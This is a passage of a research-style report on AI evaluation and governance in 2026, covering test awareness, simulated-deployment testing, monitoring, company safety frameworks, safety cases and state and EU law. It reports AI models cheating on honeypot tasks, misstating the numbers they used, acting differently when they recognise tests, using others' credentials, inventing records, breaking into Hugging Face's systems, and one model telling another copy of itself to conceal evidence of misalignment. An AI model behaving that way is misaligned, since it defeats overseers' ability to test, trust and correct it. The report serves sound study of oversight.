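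Evaluation awareness has already undermined at least one outside assessment. In January 2026, Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's system card (its technical report on the model), quoted by Ivanov. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

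### What recognition does to behaviour

The bound that includes *a* assumes that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this, from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the instructions, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

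Fable 5.2 also had the lowest average cheating rate across peralice's whole set of honeypots, at about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so the low average may overstate how honest the model is when nothing marks the task as a test.

Tests of robot control have given more mixed results. In *SayDo* (2026), the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes included a suspicion that a hazardous task was a test. It acted unsafely in 24% of those cases and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not reliably lead to caution. In one episode, a model recognised a simulated test and considered that refusing might be the right answer. It then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

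In an OpenAI study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real cases. This is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

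This seems to be because models guessed wrong about what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it respected warnings only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should record what a model thinks a test is measuring, because different guesses affect behaviour differently. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real cases only roughly, and their sample of six models is small.

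So the worst case for testing is a model that behaves well in every test it recognises, which current models often fail to do. This is only mildly reassuring, because test results that can err in either direction are hard to correct, and a more capable model would presumably guess a test's purpose correctly more often. Models that did better on OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave.

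### Making tests resemble use

As the blogger ngloverr notes, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the systematic mismatch between a system's performance in pre-release tests and its performance in use. Epic's sepsis tool had the same gap, although it could not detect that it was being tested.

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method. Researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. They count how often it misbehaves and use that rate to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. According to OpenAI, the study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of unwanted behaviour.

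The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers registered in advance, got the direction of change right 92% of the time where the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models. Forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. In 8 of 11 categories with large changes, the simulation estimated the new rate better than assuming the previous model's rate did. These results cover only a small number of categories. Models in the simulation also showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use.

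This is the best evidence so far that tests can predict a model's propensities, at least for fairly common behaviour in conversation. Agents are harder to simulate, because another model has to invent their tools' responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation, and that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Past conversations are also unlikely to contain the rare opportunities that matter most, such as a chance for the model to copy its own weights.

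Tests built from actual failures can fill part of that gap. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Anthropic has similarly used scenarios based on transcripts of real internal work. But Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

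OpenAI also gives "auditor" agents large amounts of computation to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Such a search can find rare failures that random sampling would miss, but it does not show how often they would happen in use. As with other attempts to elicit a behaviour, finding nothing does not prove that the behaviour is absent.

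### Watching real use and looking inside

Monitoring a model after release covers far more uses than tests can. If the monitors missed nothing, ten million uses without an incident would lower the upper bound on the incident rate to three in ten million. But monitors do miss incidents, and when an automatic safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done next. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face incident, it raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the break-in, but the company built that system knowing what had happened. Monitoring also counts incidents only as they occur, so it is useful only as long as each one leaves time to correct the fault.

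Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity, which could reveal that the model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in that activity, on six models. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale as before. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it, and 0.7 is far below what a regulator would want before relying on a probe. Developers cannot simply train the awareness away, because training a model against a probe or its chain of thought may teach it to avoid detection.

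Outside evaluators learn more when they see more than the finished model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's full chain of thought and told it about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found the obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. To tell real improvement from better concealment, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which conventional tests before release do not provide.

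On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. It is too early to know how much the access will help, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence.

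### Are the limits fundamental?

Barnett and Thiergart claim that evaluations have "fundamental limitations that cannot be overcome within the current paradigm". They define the current paradigm as measuring what AI systems can do by observing their behaviour. Part of their claim applies to almost anything, because observing what something does cannot establish the most it can do. Driving a thousand lorries over a bridge, for example, would not establish the heaviest load it can bear. Engineers are confident about that limit because they understand steel, and nobody yet understands neural networks in that way. Since the claim covers only behavioural testing, it leaves open whether interpretability, or a theory of how abilities arise, could one day provide an upper bound.

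The claim looks too strong for the ordinary faults of present models. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that researchers had no approach to measuring the propensities that determine how autonomous systems use their abilities. OpenAI has since used simulations to predict changes in several propensities before release, though in conversations rather than in autonomous work. Elicitation also improves with effort, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows. These limits are mostly practical, like those of drug trials, which can miss rare side effects but are still worth running.

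The claim is much stronger for a system that can recognise tests reliably and has a reason to hide something. More runs would then add almost nothing, since a would be close to 1. More realistic tests would help only if people could build a simulation that the system could not tell from real use. An advanced system would be more capable than the people testing it, and would probably detect their tests unless these took place in real use, with real consequences. Of the six requirements, the one that present evaluations are least likely to meet for such a system is that tests be representative.

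People may not be able to judge models' work competently for much longer. When software flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice read the model's account of its work and at first thought the software was wrong. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A person could still settle the matter by reading the code, but there might be nobody able to check an advanced system's research that way. A clean score would then show only that the scorers had found nothing wrong.

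Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify those assumptions to outside experts. They want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. Developers could already do much of this. For example, a developer could state how often its model mentioned being tested, how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities and which threats it left out. The rule about stopping is more drastic than it sounds, because Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about autonomous systems.

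## Company safety frameworks and safety cases

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot justify its tests. AI companies already set their own rules for responding to a worrying result and publish them in safety frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had kept a promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and six others had not.

### How an if-then commitment works

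The basic unit of a framework is an *if-then commitment*. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer will have certain protections in place, or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a good example, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons:

1. The developer names a harm and the capability that would make it more likely. Here, the harm is an attack with a known type of weapon, and the capability is giving competent help to an amateur.
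2. It sets a threshold. A model crosses this one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. It tests its models against the threshold, preferably with a margin, because a model can improve a great deal between tests.
4. It applies safeguards that it named in advance. Anthropic screens conversations for weapons-related content, exempts vetted users, rewards people who find ways round the filters and protects the model's weights against theft.
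5. If the safeguards are missing or inadequate, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are ready.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three included conditions for halting. Anthropic has since changed its fifth step.

The fourth step needs its own measurement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer should pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a developer that promises "stronger safeguards" has delivered them.

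If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about AI, because someone who doubts that a model will ever help build a weapon can still agree on what to do if one does. They can also take effect earlier than most laws, since a company can test and restrict a model before anyone outside knows it exists. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

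### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's framework from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the Google DeepMind framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025. The entry on who decides at OpenAI comes from the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research |
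| Highest level defined | Models could replace all research staff, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | "Critical": a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
| What happens there | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, published risk reports | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Mitigations, often in wording that leaves the company discretion |
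| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a separate trust | The company, with possible review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee | Little detail (12% for governance in the study by Stelling and colleagues) |
| AI research automation | Own threshold | Own category | Own category |
| Loss of control | Threshold for AI that could plausibly sabotage a company or government | Mostly research topics without thresholds | Covered partly through "instrumental reasoning", or how a model reasons about means to its ends |

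Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, although the company's own models broke into three organisations in 2026. Anthropic may restrict a model with such capabilities under other policies, as it does with Claude Mythos 5.2, but the capability that put an OpenAI model under OpenAI's strictest rules would not by itself trigger anything in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI has the opposite gap, because its 2025 framework lists autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without thresholds that would trigger a required response. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

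Some of the thresholds are also very hard to test. Anthropic's second weapons threshold concerns new agents that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators must infer the answer from partial tests and expert opinion. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. By July, its policy had reached its ninth version in under three years. Such frequent revision lets the policy keep pace with the technology, but it also lets the company change a threshold as a model approaches it.

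### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

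The designation brought stricter isolation, encryption of the copies of the model saved during training, and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and let only a small group of testers use its strongest hacking abilities. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI conceded that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

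So the framework and the Hugging Face attack together changed what OpenAI did, but the changes came late. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but it confirmed that designation only two days before it began to release Astra. It had started tightening its controls in August, when it first suspected the model was Critical, but by then much of the development was over. Axios also quotes OpenAI's claim that the safeguards then on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, OpenAI already had the necessary protection but was not using it in the laboratory.

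OpenAI's next major decision fit the if-then pattern less closely. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By late November it was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

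The reported fault was in what the model tended to do, but OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds only for what a model can do. OpenAI's managers therefore appear to have made a decision that no published threshold required. The decision is to their credit, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework and cannot count on a similar one next time.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

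Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two tests, and meeting either is enough. A model passes the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires AI progress to be twice as fast as both the pace it would have without significant help from AI and the best sustained pace without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

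Anthropic's policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computation and makes its methods three times as efficient, which together multiply its "effective" computation by nine. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one, multiplying its effective computation by 81 (9 × 9). This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, also limit progress.

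Even so, Anthropic soon had trouble telling whether its models had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

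On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in an amendment to its share sale prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the second test concerns the trend rather than any one model.

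Acting on a forecast is sensible when the alternative is waiting for test scores that arrive after the research is done, but outsiders can't check this forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not explained which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and that it redacted forecasts from METR's assessment.

Meeting the threshold triggered a set of company plans but did not require Anthropic to stop. The plans include an "eyes on everything" programme to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models past the threshold. Later in November, it postponed training its next model to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes the delay as a proactive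 step and not a response to any incident.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was stricter. It described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 split that commitment into two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list on its own.

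Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay in one case, when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In an April update, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

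In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new safety goals are explicitly not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among reasons to doubt the company's character. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53, delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices, but they don't answer the objection about broken promises, because a record of good behaviour doesn't replace a commitment that would have held the company to that behaviour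 later.

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable in itself. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also wants common standards, and cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. But Anthropic acknowledged when it gave up the pledge that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies, in their frameworks, judge risk by comparison with competitors. This is dangerous because each company can truthfully argue that it is no worse than the rest while standards fall everywhere.

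Anthropic's remaining promise to delay may never apply. Anthropic has now met its threshold for automated research, but OpenAI is automating its research too, so Anthropic seems unlikely to get clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and wording such as "we may" scored lower than "we will". They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and gave the criteria within each area different weights. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

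| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy well-established practices such as internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

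Other weaknesses would matter more with advanced systems. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them measurably. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they could apply.

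The scores measure what companies have written, not how safely they act, so a company with a high score may ignore its framework and one with a low score may still take great care. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether commitments were present, so a threshold set far too high would still earn marks. The low totals partly reflect a deliberately demanding benchmark, which one of the researchers had helped to develop. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite, so the version that scored highest is no longer in force.

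xAI shows what can happen when nothing holds a company to its text. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, did not contain them.

### How the EU Code gives frameworks legal weight

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify how. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a method. A company that signs the chapter must write a framework that meets its criteria, give the framework to the AI Office and apply it to each model. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, so a company that ignores its own framework loses its most convenient evidence of compliance. The AI Office can then ask for an explanation and, if necessary,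 enforce the Act's duties.

The Code also limits a company's freedom to choose which dangers to consider. Signatories must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so that framework alone would not meet this requirement.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet European and Californian law. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which goes beyond legal requirements. The new document covers released models, but OpenAI says it applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic published a similar compliance document in December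 2025, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

As a result, the law applies most directly to the narrower documents, while the best-known promises remain voluntary. California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. That gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a breach of a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to prove.

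### What a safety case adds

An if-then commitment concerns one capability at a time, whereas a *safety case* has to cover the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators in several safety-critical industries already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

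A safety case is made up of *claims*, which are statements that must be true for the system to be safe, *evidence*, such as test results and other observations, and *arguments*, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a critic can see which step is weak. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give positive reasons for thinking that the system is safe. Under an if-then commitment, the developer can carry on until a test shows danger.

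Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case for current models. One chapter asks whether Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and answers with eight claims. A simplified version with three claims shows how such an argument works:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably lacks strong covert capabilities | A model that cannot work unnoticed will find it hard to do lasting damage | Capability tests |
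| A severe hidden fault that affects all its behaviour is very unlikely | Similar training has not produced one before, and a search found none | Earlier models, training experiments, an alignment assessment |
| Anthropic would probably prevent the worst harm from a smaller fault | A model would have to get past several layers of protection | Tests of monitoring, isolated test environments, reviews of code changes |

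An illustrative calculation shows how the claims work together. Let m be the probability that the model is inclined to commit sabotage, c the probability that a model so inclined could do it covertly, and d the probability that the safeguards would then miss it. The risk is the product of the three:

risk = m × c × d

If m is 2%, c is 5% and d is 20%, the risk is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The risk can be this low without any single number being tiny, which is why developers like to have several layers of defence.

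Anthropic rates its second claim "very unlikely" to be wrong, but rates the four strands of evidence for it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to mislead. Several moderately strong strands can together give strong support, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists some possible common causes of failure, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

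### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

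The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release.

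The proposal takes the question of who decides more seriously than most frameworks do. Several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for a run would be assessed on its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

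This would have helped in July, when OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use, and another before release. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet and was using its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment.

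However, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. A research head who stops a training run bears the blame for the delay, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. An outside reviewer would at least not risk a bonus by objecting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training as well as release.

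### The premise that fails for an advanced system

The simplified safety case for Mythos 5 depends most on its first claim, that the model probably cannot do much harm unnoticed. Under Anthropic's policy, the case against sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". An advanced system would be better than human experts at writing software and finding flaws in it, so nobody could honestly claim that it lacked the skill to hide what it was doing.

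Without that claim, the rest of the argument gets much weaker. Suppose that the system is exactly as well aligned as before, so m stays at 2%, but that it could certainly act covertly and the safeguards would miss 90% of its attempts:

risk = 0.02 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8%

The risk is now 90 times as high, although the system is no more inclined to do harm. The 2% figure for m would also no longer be credible, because it rests partly on an alignment assessment, and a system that can conceal its actions can probably conceal its inclinations too. If a credible figure were 20%, the risk would be 18%.

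A developer would then have to show that the system will not try to cause harm, or that people can contain it if it does. Researchers are developing methods of supervising systems more capable than themselves, but nobody has shown that these methods work when the gap in ability is very large. According to Anews, OpenAI warned on 30 November that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which at least ties the limit to the part of the safety case that would fail.

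Reviewers of a safety case also need evidence free from the system's influence. The August risk report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. This is a sensible use of a capable model, as long as people can check its comments. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that once research is highly automated, AI systems may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The policy recommends very high standards of proof in that case, but people would have to apply them to work they might not be able to follow.

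## Incident reports, audits and penalties

Companies write safety frameworks and safety cases to prevent failures. Regulators in most industries also learn from the failures that still happen. A company discloses what went wrong, an outsider checks its account, an authority punishes any breach, and lawmakers revise the rule. This cycle starts after something has gone wrong, so it needs time to correct mistakes. It also needs someone who can recognise and understand the failure.

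The intrusions of summer 2026 have been through part of the cycle. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and METR investigated it. No penalty has followed, since California considered the attack below its reporting threshold and the European Commission is still asking questions. Revision has begun, though. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that, like that of OpenAI's own agents in July, could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

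### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 came first. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from it considerably, but IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The table compares these laws with the EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
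|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Publication | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; risk documents go to the AI Office |
| Incident reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
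| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | None every year, but the AI Office can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had been reportable in both states, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August in California and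 by 23 July in Illinois, ten days after the attack ended.

Incident reports go to different authorities in each state. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists the Department of Financial Services as the recipient in New York. Incident reports can be brief. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

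Other developers may learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records law and allows officials to share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention other AI companies. The public gets an annual summary that combines incidents and omits names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy protects information that could help attackers, but if Anthropic had filed a confidential report in the spring, OpenAI would not necessarily have learned of it before its July test.

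SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but in AGORA's copy of the statute, the clause on fines applies only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue must report these incidents but apparently faces no fine if it doesn't.

### What California's first year has shown

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. It begins with a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand the risks but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by producing evidence. Companies design their own protections and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims.

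During SB 53's first year, several previously hypothetical risks were documented, including models breaking into outside databases. Much of the public evidence came from the companies' own announcements, a victim and METR rather than from reports under the law. The first official summary of incidents was not yet due. Singer and colleagues also describe basic choices California still has to make, such as which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be and how officials should decide which incident reports to examine first.

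They recommend that California build up the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. These moves suggest that few experts are available to the companies, the state and any independent auditor. They don't discredit the report, which the contributors worked on in earlier jobs.

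Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted the main weakness before the law took effect. SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Governor Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker one against checking whether companies keep their own commitments.

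### Who checks the companies

Illinois is the first state to require such a check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the conditions:

- The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
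- The auditor can read the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
- The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee is guaranteed.

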